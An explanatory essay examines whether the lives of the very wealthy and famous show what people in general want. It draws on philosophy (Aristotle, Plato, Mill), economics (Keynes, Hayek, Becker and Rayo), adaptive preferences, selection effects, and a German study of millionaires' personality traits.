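# Are the Preferences of the Very Wealthy and Famous a Reliable Guide to Human Desires?

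## What is the argument from the lives of the rich, and what does it assume?

People often judge what human beings want by looking at how the very wealthy and the famous live. The argument is that most people cannot afford much of what they might like, so their conduct is a poor guide to their desires. Someone with a vast fortune can have nearly anything, so that person's choices ought to show what others would do with the same freedom. On this view, if the rich buy islands or keep working at seventy, that is what people are like once nothing stops them. Some writers similarly use billionaires' giving to infer how generous everyone would be with far more money.

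An early version of the argument appears in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle observes that most people identify the good with pleasure, which he thinks a taste fit for beasts. He does not dismiss their view at once, though, because many people in high places share the tastes of Sardanapalus, a legendary Assyrian king known among the Greeks for his luxury. How much Aristotle concedes here depends on the translation. In W. D. Ross's version, most people "get some ground for their view" from the conduct of the powerful, which makes that conduct evidence. In another translation, their views merely "receive consideration", which may mean only that a philosopher has to answer an opinion that important people hold. Aristotle does not explain why the tastes of the powerful should count for more than anyone else's. The natural explanation is that a king can have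 whatever he likes and still wants the same things as most people.

The economist John Maynard Keynes used the inference in a forecast. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. People would then have to find something to do with their leisure. To judge how they would manage, he looked at the wealthy, who already had leisure. He called them "our advance guard", scouts in the promised land, and thought most of them had failed disastrously. Friedrich Hayek later used a similar image to defend the rich. Keynes also cited the wives of the well-to-do in England and the United States, whom wealth had relieved of cooking and mending and who, he thought, were breaking down because they had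 nothing more amusing to do.

Two sentences after calling the rich an advance guard, Keynes wrote that he felt sure everyone else, with a little more experience, would use abundance quite differently from them. They would do more for themselves than the rich did, share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week, and stop admiring the love of money.

The two halves of Keynes's argument can be reconciled if he thought the idle rich were failing at the problem of how to fill their leisure, rather than living as they really wished. He did single out those who had an independent income but no duties or ties. The lives of the rich would then be good evidence that leisure is hard to fill, but poor evidence of what people would choose once they had learned to fill it. He gives little argument for his hope that people will learn this, beyond his own confidence and a prediction that morals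 would change once the accumulation of wealth stopped mattering. Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *All the Interesting Questions, Almost All the Wrong Reasons*, complain that he never substantiated his division of humanity into types such as the vulgar rich man and the neurotic housewife.

Other economists think Keynes should have trusted the example of the rich less than he did. Becker and Rayo (2008), in *Why Keynes Underestimated Consumption and Overestimated Leisure for the Long Run*, argue that English gentlemen misled him about working hours. A gentleman who lives on rents and shares loses no income by taking the afternoon off, whereas a surgeon on a high hourly wage loses a lot. Higher wages let people afford more leisure (the income effect), but they also make each hour of leisure cost more in lost pay (the substitution effect). The gentlemen felt mainly the income effect, while most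 people who grew richer over the following century did so through their earnings and felt both. Becker and Rayo put the growth of British and American incomes since 1930 at four- to fivefold already, so Keynes was right about income. But Epstein and Kimball report that in a large set of OECD countries, consumption per person more than tripled between 1960 and 2019 with no robust sign of the leisure boom he expected.

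The criticism is slightly unfair to Keynes, who did say that people would depart from the habits of the rich. But he still predicted the gentlemen's short hours while rejecting the rest of their way of life, and those hours depended more than their other habits on where their money came from.

### Preferences, options and samples

Much of the disagreement depends on what "want" means. A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". There are at least three ways to find out what someone prefers, and they can give different answers for the same person.

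A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person chose out of the available options, which economists call the *choice set*. On the simplest rule, someone who picks X when Y was also available considers X at least as good as Y. A commuter who takes the bus when she could have walked reveals a preference for the bus over walking. Her choice doesn't show whether she would prefer a car she can't afford, because the car was never in her choice set. A *constraint* is anything that removes an option from the choice set or makes it harder to choose, including price, time, law, norms and scrutiny. Norms are easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who forgot about manners would conclude that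 she prefers going without to eating an apple.

A *stated preference* is what a person reports when asked. *So you want to be very rich?*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes a survey that asked almost 8,000 people in 33 countries how much money they would want for an "absolutely ideal" life. Most did not want to be billionaires. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* presents this as a refutation of the old economic belief that people's wants are unlimited. The survey may not refute that belief, since nearly all of these people were guessing at a life they had never led, and someone who names a few million today might want more after getting it. But anyone who thinks that billionaires simply do what everybody wishes to do still has to explain these answers.

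A *considered preference* is what a person would want with full information and after careful reflection. The economist John Harsanyi called these informed preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it is the best treatment. The best treatment for him is medicine A. Ron's stated preference is for B, and so is his revealed preference if he gets to choose, but his considered preference is for A. Harsanyi stresses that nobody can observe considered preferences directly. They are theoretical constructs, for rich people as much as for anyone else.

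A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when people end up in a sample because of traits related to what is being measured. For example, a survey of people at a gym would probably overstate how much people in general enjoy exercise. Billionaires are a selected group in at least some respects. *Beauty Too Rich for Use*, a study of their fortunes and looks, found that they were better educated and better-looking than average for their age. But among the billionaires, neither education nor looks was related to the size of their fortunes. So a researcher who compared billionaires only with one another could easily miss a trait that sets the whole group apart.

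The last term, *value learning*, comes from artificial intelligence and means having an AI system infer what people want, from behaviour or other evidence, so that the system can act on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the researcher Nate Soares with the name "value learning problem". In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. The agent might have learned from her past bookings that she wouldn't want one.

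Ellis and Huang tested revealed preference on 267 people choosing between pairs of lotteries. An AI that had seen 13 of a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of that person's later ones, against 71% for an AI that had only the person's written instructions. Two observed choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did. These conditions suit revealed preference, because the experimenters wrote the menus and so knew exactly what each person had turned down. Nobody has such a list for the life of a billionaire or a bus commuter. This matters in practice because, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out, the common methods of training AI models on human preferences rest on revealed preference theory.

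### The five assumptions

Any choice depends both on what a person wants and on what that person can have. Someone who reads human desires off the lives of the rich sees a difference between those lives and ordinary ones, and puts it down entirely to what the rich can have. That step needs a good deal of support. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Limits keep most people from acting on their wants.
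2. Wealth and fame remove those limits.
3. The rich and famous had typical wants to begin with.
4. Becoming rich or famous did not change those wants.
5. What the public sees of the rich and famous is typical of them.
6. Therefore, the lives of the rich and famous, as the public sees them, show what most people want.

Suppose that the very wealthy people one hears about own several large houses, and that someone concludes that most people want several large houses.

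If (1) is false, ordinary people could have afforded a second house, perhaps a cheap cottage, but preferred to spend the money on something else. In that case, their own choices show well enough what they want, and the rich must have different tastes.

If (2) is false, the rich are choosing under limits of their own. They may buy a house abroad to satisfy a tax rule or to keep photographers at a distance. The purchase would then be a sensible response to unusual constraints, and people without those constraints might have no use for it.

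Assumption (3), that the rich had typical wants at the outset, is harder to check, because a selection effect can look just like the effect of freedom. Buss and Schmitt (2018), in *Mate Preferences and Their Behavioral Manifestations*, hold that evolved mate preferences must show in the behaviour of at least some people, such as those whom others find highly desirable and who are free to choose. This resembles the argument from the rich. Their evidence includes marriage records from South Korea. The 1,088,457 men who married Korean women were typically several years older than their wives, while the 45,528 who paid for a bride from a developing country married much younger women, with a gap that reached two decades in the older cohorts. Buss and Schmitt think this happened because the men who paid could act on their preferences. They may be right, but these men were a small minority, and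 the records could also be explained by their having cared more about youth than the million who did not go abroad for a wife. In the same way, people who make a fortune and then buy five houses may always have been unusually fond of owning things.

If (4) is false, the rich once had ordinary wants and have since acquired others. Becker and Rayo argue that most material consumption is strongly habit-forming, in that buyers get used to their latest purchase and soon aspire to the next, and that buyers also pay attention to what their peers have. If so, a person may want a fourth house largely because he has three and his neighbours have five. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects to AI systems that treat preferences as fixed targets, arguing that people form preferences partly through their interactions with the system.

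As for (5), *Billionaire Superstar* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2024) counts 741 billionaires in the United States, only some of whom have what it calls superstar status. A newspaper reader who could describe the lives of a dozen would know about fewer than 2% of them. Billionaires who live quietly in one house are less likely to be among that dozen, because magazines have little to photograph.

If one of the five assumptions is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Most people might want several houses anyway. The argument needs all five assumptions, which is demanding even if each seems plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In reality each is a matter of degree, so it is usually more useful to ask how far an assumption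 fails, and in which direction.

### Three different conclusions

"What most people want" in (6) is also ambiguous. Someone who argues from the lives of the rich may be trying to show what most people would do if they were rich, what they want now, or what is good for them. Each conclusion needs different support.

Keynes was asking what people would do if they were rich. It does not matter much for that question whether wealth changes people's wants, since it would presumably change the wants of the newly rich too. It does matter how they get the money, as Becker and Rayo's point about the gentlemen shows, and whether they get rich alone or all together. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs that they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. The goods that meet the second kind of need are called *positional goods*,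 because people value them for how they compare with what others have. One lottery winner can buy the grandest house in town, but if everyone in town wins, most of them will have to spend the money on something else. Today's rich live among people who are not rich, so their spending is a better guide to what a single winner would do than to what a whole town of winners would do.

The lives of the rich are not a reliable guide to what people want now if becoming rich changes what a person wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, point out that a person can have preferences about hypothetical situations, such as what to do on becoming emperor of Rome. A woman may sincerely prefer, today, that as emperor she would empty the prisons. If power would harden her, watching emperors is a good way to predict what she would do as emperor, but not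 to learn what she wants now.

To reach a conclusion about what is good for people, the argument must also assume that those who are free to choose choose well. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone whose bad rule of thumb leads him to consistently minimise his own happiness. An economist could fit a preference ranking to his choices, but it would be absurd to treat that ranking as a measure of his well-being. Harsanyi proposes counting only considered preferences and excluding "spurious" ones, such as a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Excluding such tastes could rule out a fair amount of what the rich and famous buy.

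In Book X, Aristotle returns to the powerful and challenges the step from what they pursue to what is good. He says people think amusements belong to happiness because those in despotic positions spend their leisure on them, "but perhaps such people prove nothing". Virtue and reason, he argues, do not depend on holding power, and rulers who have never tasted a purer pleasure fall back on bodily ones, much as boys suppose that whatever boys value is best. These rulers lack experience of the alternatives, which Plato and John Stuart Mill also required of anyone who would rank one pleasure above another. Aristotle does not deny that they want what they pursue or that they are free to pursue it.

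## Why might people with fewer limits be better witnesses to what people want?

Aristotle's despots may be poor judges of how to live and still be better evidence of what people want than their subjects are. A subject who never asks for a palace may have stopped wanting one because he had no hope of getting it. If many people have given up desires this way, their choices and even their honest answers will understate what they would want if they could get it. An observer might then learn more from someone who never had to give up those desires.

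### Wants that shrink to fit

The social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, explained this trimming with an old fable. A hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a want that has shifted to fit what a person can get an *adaptive preference*. He was arguing against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. They would see no harm in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he cannot have them. Neither revealed nor stated preferences would show that the fox had wanted the grapes, because he walks past them and, if asked, says he doesn't care for them.

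The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people who had never had much. He wrote that a sense of what is feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". As Nussbaum recounts in *Women and Human Development*, Sen relied on a survey that a public health institute carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their own health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be worse fed and less healthy. Sen took the gap as a sign of quiet acceptance. But the survey measured how people rated their health, not what they wanted. A widow with a low standard for "healthy" might still have gladly taken medicine if offered it.

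The philosopher Martha Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way to live. Afterwards they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and Nussbaum reports that they would not have chosen to go back.

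Anyone judging by these women's earlier conduct would have concluded that they didn't much mind dirty water. An observer could have avoided that mistake by looking at how the rich live, or at how anyone else with clean water lives, such as a bus driver in a town with decent pipes. The argument from adaptation therefore gives a good reason to look at people slightly better off than the ones in question, but much less reason to skip everyone in between and look at the very rich.

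In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that limits don't usually shrink people's wants. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose something, given adequate information. The fox would jump for the grapes as soon as they came within reach, so he preferred them all along and had only stopped craving them. When dieting, Baber walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but she would return at once if someone made a convincing low-calorie Stilton. She applies the same reasoning to Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker whom Nussbaum describes as accepting lower pay than men for heavier work. Jayamma would take a better job if anyone offered her one. Since nobody will, she settles for the least bad option and spares herself the frustration.

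If Baber is right, poor people's wants are intact, and their choices understate those wants only because they have few options. That still favours people with more options as witnesses. It also suggests a more direct method, which is to give the same poor people more options and see what they choose. An observer who watches richer people instead has to assume that both groups had the same tastes.

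Whether Baber is right probably varies from case to case. Ingrid Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts) describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running study of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. Many could have stayed but left, which looks like a real change in what they wanted. But some of them may have had families who needed another wage. The philosopher Serene Khader warns against mistaking such practical obstacles for facts about someone's psychology, and against overlooking the trade-offs people make between one good and another. David Clark's review of the evidence from development studies found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Some people do stop wanting what they cannot have, but nobody has shown that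 this explains most of the difference between rich and poor lives.

An observer also has to decide which abandoned wants to count. Nussbaum once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world, and many children want to fly like birds. Like the fox, people drop such wishes because they can't fulfill them, and she thinks they are generally better off for it. An observer who counted every wish dropped for this reason would conclude that most adults want to fly. Nussbaum's solution is to ask which goods people have a right to, and to worry about adaptation only for those goods. That may be right for writing a constitution, which is her purpose. But it doesn't support the argument from the rich, because a theory of justice, rather than the conduct of the rich, then determines which wants count.

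### Whether luxury distorts wants too

Nussbaum remarks in passing that privileged people get used to being pampered, and may be unusually discontented when the person who pampered them is gone. If so, the choices of the rich could overstate what people want, much as the choices of the poor understate it.

By Elster's test for whether necessity has shaped a want, the rich have an advantage as witnesses. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not, necessity cannot explain the want. A billionaire who always flies by private jet passes because she could buy an ordinary ticket, while a villager who is content with dirty water fails because she has no other water to choose. But Elster claims only to have excluded one kind of suspect want, and habit can form a want where there is no necessity. Someone who has flown privately for twenty years is free to queue at an airport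 but may find the idea intolerable, even though it never bothered her at thirty.

Scarcity and luxury therefore affect wants differently. Scarcity hides options from people, while luxury leaves the cheaper options open but makes them less appealing. If scarcity lowers people's wants and luxury raises them, then what people would want without either lies somewhere in between, and the spending of the rich is at best an upper limit.

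People who grew up poor complicate this further, because they may keep the wants they formed in poverty after they become rich. Nussbaum discusses an example that the philosopher Richard Brandt took from the newspaper column Dear Abby, in which a woman complained about her husband. He had grown up fatherless in the Depression and was now quite wealthy, but he still bought second-hand clothes, ate stale bread and saved obsessively for his old age. Brandt compares him to laboratory rats that have gone hungry and then hoard food once there is plenty, and thinks his desire to save would weaken if he understood where it came from. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call a desire for money exaggerated without some view of how much is reasonable. Whichever of them is right, the husband could afford far more than he once could, but his wants still fitted his earlier poverty. An observer who assumed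 he was free of the effects of scarcity would mistake those wants for what people want when they have few limits.

Heirs escape this problem, since they never went short. They are also the people who have had longest to get used to luxury.

### Who has tried both?

Another reason to trust the rich is that many of them have lived both on little and on a great deal, whereas most people have only lived on little. John Stuart Mill's test for ranking pleasures gives such experience special authority. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. These judges must be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and if they disagree, the majority decides.

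Mill used the test to place the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body. One could also use it to compare wealth with modest means. A founder who grew up in a rented flat and now owns an estate could give the money away and be back in a flat within the year, but very few people in her position do. Almost all the people who have experienced both therefore seem to prefer wealth.

The founder's verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because giving up a fortune differs from never having had one. Nussbaum cites the legal theorist Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, the finding that people value an item more when they own it than when they could buy it. This effect may explain the founder's attachment to her estate. She was also twenty-two when she lived in the flat, so she is comparing youth with middle age as well as little money with a lot. And even if she does prefer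 wealth on the whole, she may mostly value not having to worry about bills. She could have had that for a small fraction of what she owns, so her verdict doesn't particularly support wanting an estate.

She may also fail the condition that a judge must still be able to enjoy both. Mill compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily from lack of use. He is explaining why some people start out full of high ideals and sink into indolence and selfishness. In his view they never chose the lower pleasures over the higher, because they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones. Similarly, a rich woman who can no longer enjoy a cheap holiday would be an incompetent judge of cheap holidays. But anyone can use this argument to dismiss a judge who gives an answer they dislike. It should count against a witness only where there is separate evidence that she has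 lost the capacity, for example if she tried a cheap holiday again and was miserable.

Someone born rich fails at an earlier point. Mill says that if a fool or a pig disagrees with Socrates about which life is better, it is because they know only their own side of the question. An heir, similarly, has known only wealth. She can rent a small flat for a year, but she won't learn what it is like to worry about the rent, because she knows she can leave. Most poor people are no better qualified, since they have known only poverty. Mill's test leaves a fairly small group of people who have moved from one condition to the other. Rich people who went bankrupt qualify as much as founders who became rich, although they are rarely asked what people do when they can have anything.

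### Doing as one pleases without punishment

In Plato's dialogues, the limit on people is usually punishment rather than scarcity. In Book II of the *Republic*, Glaucon argues for injustice so that Socrates can answer him. He says people agree to be just only because they have found that they cannot wrong others without being wronged themselves. He tells of a shepherd in Lydia, usually called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and says both would behave the same way. On his account, everyone wants to do what people do when they can't be punished.

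Glaucon's argument is much stronger because he imagines two rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. If only the unjust man had a ring, his crimes might reflect nothing but his character. Giving one to each man separates the effect of impunity from the effect of character. People who generalise from actual tyrants can't do this, because they have no just men with the same power to compare. But Glaucon's experiment is imaginary, and he assumes that the just man would give in, which is what he needed to show.

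Even if he would, Plato has another objection, which is that such a man would not be doing what he wants. In Plato's *Gorgias*, a teacher of rhetoric called Polus admires orators because, like despots, they can kill, rob or banish whomever they please. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they want.

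Socrates builds the argument in small steps (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, Perseus digital library). A patient who swallows nasty medicine wishes for health, not the medicine, and a merchant on a dangerous voyage wishes for the wealth at the end of it, not the voyage. In general, when people do one thing for the sake of another, they wish for the second thing. People also kill, banish and confiscate for the sake of something else, because they think they will be better off. So if a despot has a man killed and is worse off as a result, he has done what he thought fit but not what he wished. Polus, by now answering reluctantly, agrees.

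The simplest view of revealed preference doesn't allow this distinction. On that view, the despot preferred the man dead, since he could have spared him and did not. Socrates would say that the choice shows only what the despot believed would serve his ends. Harsanyi's patient Ron showed the same gap between revealed and considered preferences when he chose the wrong medicine for pneumonia. Removing every external limit does not close this gap, because a ring or a fortune only gives its owner more ways to act on his beliefs, which can be as mistaken as anyone else's.

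But Polus concedes too much. Some people want an enemy dead because they hate him, and expect no further benefit. They want the killing itself, so a mistake about what it will bring can't show that they didn't want it. Socrates avoids this objection by assuming that people kill only for the sake of the good, and that "the good" is what really benefits them, whatever they believe about it. Anyone who accepts both assumptions can deny that people want almost anything they pursue, as long as he thinks it is bad for them. A more modest version of the argument still holds. When someone chooses a thing as a means, the choice is evidence of a want only if the person was right about what it would bring. A man who buys a large house because he likes large rooms has shown that he wants large rooms. If he bought it so that his children would visit, and they don't, someone who copied him would repeat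 his mistake.

Defenders of the inference can answer that ordinary people's choices reflect both their mistakes and their limits, while those of the powerful reflect only mistakes, so the powerful should still be the better evidence. This would follow if both groups made equally large mistakes. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since a billionaire loses little by choosing carelessly. He may buy a fifth house on a passing whim if it costs him a thousandth of his fortune. A teacher who saves for ten years to buy a piano has shown how much she wants it. A purchase that costs little relative to the buyer's wealth may still show which option he ranked higher, but it shows very little about how strongly he wanted it.

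Polus also cites a famous ruler, Archelaus, who took the throne of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and a half-brother of about seven. Polus thinks Archelaus is plainly happy. Socrates says he doesn't know, because he has never met him. He would say the same even of the king of Persia, since he doesn't know how educated or just the king is. Polus finds this absurd, and adds that Archelaus never repented. But a man can be unhappy without feeling remorse, and Polus's only other evidence is a list of the things Archelaus did.

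### Scouts and foragers

Plato's objections matter less to someone who wants only a forecast. If the things the rich enjoy today are what everyone else will choose in fifty years, then the rich are useful evidence even if nobody can know what they feel. Hayek (1960) argues in *The Common Sense of Progress*, an extract from *The Constitution of Liberty*, that relatively poor Americans and Europeans could by then afford a car, a refrigerator, a radio or an aeroplane trip because richer people had earlier bought them as luxuries. He describes the rich as scouts who try out ways of living and whose spending pays for the experiment. He thought that even a planned economy would have to appoint a class of people to try new things before everyone else.

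The car is Hayek's best example. In 1899, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Blame the Rich*, the wealthy Alva Vanderbilt Belmont held a motor parade on her lawn in Newport, Rhode Island. Guests drove round an obstacle course of dummy policemen, nursemaids and babies in carriages, and the driver who "killed" the fewest won a prize. A visitor could not have known from the event that ordinary families would come to want cars but not lawns full of dummy nursemaids. Lists of luxuries that spread, such as Hayek's, leave out the ones that everybody has forgotten.

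The later buyers did not necessarily want what Belmont's guests wanted, either. The archaeologist Brian Hayden, whose work the magazine describes, argues that ambitious rich people drove the development of glass, metalworking and indoor plumbing in order to show off, and that everyone else then found ways to make these things cheaply and put them to practical use. Some of his claims are disputed, and Melinda Zeder, a specialist in early agriculture, rejects his theory that competitive feasting led to farming. But if he is right about plumbing, what the rich wanted correctly predicted what other people would buy, though the two groups wanted it for different reasons. Some later car buyers may hardly have wanted a car at all. Once shops and jobs have moved out of walking distance, a family may buy a car because it can no longer manage without one. Hayek partly admits this when he says it is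 uncertain whether most people want most of the results of progress, and that a majority, if asked, would probably vote to prevent many of them.

A luxury may fail to spread even if nearly everyone would like it, because some luxuries can't be supplied to everyone. Before the First World War, the big country houses of Britain often had ten to twenty servants, and hardly anyone lives like that now. Ordinary people may still like having someone else cook and clean, but there aren't enough people for every household to employ ten servants, since the servants have households too. Hayek recognises that personal services can never become available to all, and counts them among the advantages that progress takes away from the rich. As other people's wages rise, servants cost more. The success of washing machines suggests that many people did want the clean clothes that servants provided.

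In *Forage vs Farm Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that humans evolved as foragers and that farming, which began only about ten thousand years ago, pushed them into behaviour that did not come naturally. In his account, farming societies produced this behaviour through religion, honour and other social pressures, which weigh more heavily on the poor. As these pressures ease with wealth, people drift back towards the attitudes of foragers. Hanson thinks this explains much of the difference between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes. He expects further wealth to bring less war and cruelty, more sexual promiscuity and more respect for nature. But he also expects people to keep accepting the discipline of schools and workplaces, even though it is unlike foraging life, because it produces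 the wealth.

If Hanson is right, richer people are better witnesses because they are closer to what human beings were like before farming trained them. But he concedes in another post, *Keynes' Forager Future*, that people still work hard for material wealth, and that in his own society the lower classes have moved furthest from marriage, religion and full-time work. This is awkward for a theory that wealth frees people from farmers' habits. His explanation is that the lower classes rely heavily on what others share with them. If so, support from any source frees people from these habits, whether or not they are rich.

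Hanson has since proposed a rival explanation of many of the same trends. *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* suggests that people evolved to judge their rank in society by their absolute wealth. This worked fairly well while all societies were about equally poor. Since the industrial revolution, it has misled hundreds of millions of people of average rank into feeling and behaving like an elite. They pursue education, art, travel and politics because these once made sense for someone near the top. On this view, growing rich replaces one set of active instincts with another, and the behaviour of the rich is no closer than anyone else's to what people want underneath.

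The two explanations differ most clearly on why richer people have fewer children. If Hanson's forager theory is correct, farming societies pressed people to have large families, and richer people have fewer children because they are freer to please themselves. If the status theory is correct, richer people put off having children to collect accomplishments, as a young woman long ago might have practised music in the hope of becoming a queen with many descendants. Hanson later added that ancient kings and queens must have responded to some further cue to start having children, perhaps that others obeyed their orders. Others obey the very rich too, and one researcher found that the people on the 1982 *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans were having up to 38% more children than other Americans. This evidence is weak, since rich men can also afford more children and more marriages. But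 it fits the status theory better, because if the forager theory were correct, the richest people should have had the smallest families.

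## Were the rich and famous typical before they became rich and famous?

The people on the 1982 *Forbes* list may have had large families because they had always wanted a lot of most things, children included, and someone with that kind of appetite is more likely to get rich. If so, wealth had little to do with their wish for children. Neither of Hanson's theories allows for this possibility. Comparing the list with other Americans can't rule it out, because the comparison shows only that the two groups differ, and one of them was selected for its wealth.

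### How a weak correlation becomes a large gap

A simple statistical model shows how strong such a selection effect can be. Suppose that a trait, such as the desire to outdo other people, makes success more likely, and that both the trait and success follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The correlation between them, *r*, is 0 if the trait is no help in predicting success and 1 if it predicts success perfectly. In this model, people whose success is *s* standard deviations above the mean are, on average, *r* × *s* standard deviations above the mean on the trait. For the most successful 0.1% of people, the calculation runs:

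1. The top 0.1% begins 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.
2. Most people in this group are only just past that line and a few are far beyond it. Their average success is the height of the bell curve at the line divided by the share of people past it, which is 0.00337 ÷ 0.001, or about 3.37 standard deviations.
3. If *r* is 0.5, they average 0.5 × 3.37 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. That is near the 95th percentile of the whole population.
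4. If *r* is 0.2, they average 0.2 × 3.37 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, near the 75th percentile.

A correlation of 0.2 is weak enough that about a quarter of these very successful people would still have less of the trait than the average person, so counterexamples would be easy to find. With a correlation of 0.5, fewer than 3% would be below average.

The gap also grows as success becomes more extreme. America's 741 billionaires make up about three in every million adults, a group that would average about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean in success. If the correlation between success and the trait is 0.2, their average on the trait would be near the 83rd percentile. If the model is roughly right, the people least limited by money are also the least typical. But the model assumes that the trait matters as much at the very top as lower down. If the difference between a large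 fortune and an enormous one is mostly luck, billionaires may be no less typical than ordinary millionaires.

### Millionaires and their heirs

Psychologists have seldom tested the very rich, who are few and hard to reach. *The rich are different* (Leckelt, Richter and colleagues, 2019) included only 130 Germans with at least €1 million in financial assets. Some of the same researchers later published a much larger study, *The personality traits of self-made and inherited millionaires* (Leckelt, König and colleagues, 2022). It compared 1,125 Germans who had at least €1 million in net wealth, the top 1.6% of the country, with 23,721 who had less than €800,000. Everyone answered the same short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits and rated their own willingness to take risks.

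The largest difference was in risk tolerance, where the millionaires scored 0.63 standard deviations higher. They were also less neurotic (less prone to worry) by 0.50, more open to new experience by 0.33, more extraverted by 0.22 and more conscientious by 0.18. They were very slightly less agreeable, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education.

These figures can be used to estimate the correlations in the selection model. People in the top 1.6% average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in wealth, so a gap of 0.63 standard deviations in risk tolerance implies a correlation of about 0.25 between the two. The gap in extraversion implies a correlation below 0.1. The real correlations are therefore much closer to 0.2 than to 0.5, at least for these traits. If the correlation for risk tolerance were the same at every level of wealth, American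 billionaires would average around the 88th percentile in risk tolerance. That is a long extrapolation, since only 61 of the Germans had at least €10 million. Rainer Zitelmann, who interviewed 45 people with at least that much, writes in WealthBriefing that his results agree with the German study.

These are traits, and nobody asked the millionaires about their wants, such as how many houses they would like. But risk tolerance is close to a preference, since it partly means preferring a gamble to a safe option. An observer who saw rich people bet their savings on new companies would probably be wrong to conclude that everyone would do so if they could afford to.

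The differences could still result from having money, since it is easier to take risks when you won't lose your house if they go badly. Heirs can help show whether wealth makes people bold or bold people become wealthy, because heirs have money they didn't have to earn. If wealth makes people bold, heirs should be bold too. The table gives average scores from Leckelt and colleagues, adjusted for age, sex and education. "Self-made" people are those who credited their wealth mainly to running a business or working for themselves. The first column covers people with less than €800,000 who were neither self-made nor heirs.

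| Trait (scale) | Other non-millionaires | Self-made non-millionaires | Millionaire heirs | Self-made millionaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance (0–10) | 5.09 | 6.31 | 5.78 | 6.83 |
| Neuroticism (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 2.86 |
| Openness (1–7) | 4.58 | 4.97 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| Extraversion (1–7) | 4.91 | 5.25 | 4.95 | 5.26 |
| Conscientiousness (1–7) | 5.78 | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.05 |

Heirs are hardly more extraverted than non-millionaires, while self-made people who never got rich are as extraverted as those who did. Extraversion therefore seems to be linked to building a business and to have little to do with owning a fortune. The evidence on risk tolerance is mixed, since heirs score about 40% of the way from the first column to the last.

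Neuroticism looks different. Heirs are more neurotic than self-made millionaires, as Leckelt and colleagues stress, but they are much closer to those millionaires than to the people in the first column. This may well be because having money makes people calmer.

Heirs are an imperfect comparison group. There were only 136 of them, against 517 self-made millionaires, and they included people who had married into money rather than being born into it. Children of risk-tolerant founders may also have inherited that trait, in which case the table overstates the effect of money on risk tolerance. But heirs who lost their fortunes on risky bets were no longer millionaires and so dropped out of the group, which would make heirs look more cautious than they are.

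The study also doesn't show that the self-made were bold before they started, since running a business may have made them bold. Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, expects that personality and wealth affect each other. A study that followed people from school onwards could test this. Whether founders were born bold or became bold at work hardly matters to the argument from the rich, though, because most people are not like founders in either case, and giving them money would not obviously change that.

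### Comparing billionaires with one another

In *Beauty Too Rich for Use*, looks and education set billionaires apart from other people but were unrelated to the size of their fortunes. The selection model can also explain this pattern. Everyone in the top 0.1% is extremely successful, so success varies little within the group. Its standard deviation there is about 0.26, compared with 1 in the whole population. A trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with success in the whole population therefore has a correlation of only about 0.15 within the group. A correlation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.05, and a researcher would need roughly 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it, which is about four times the number of billionaires in the United States.

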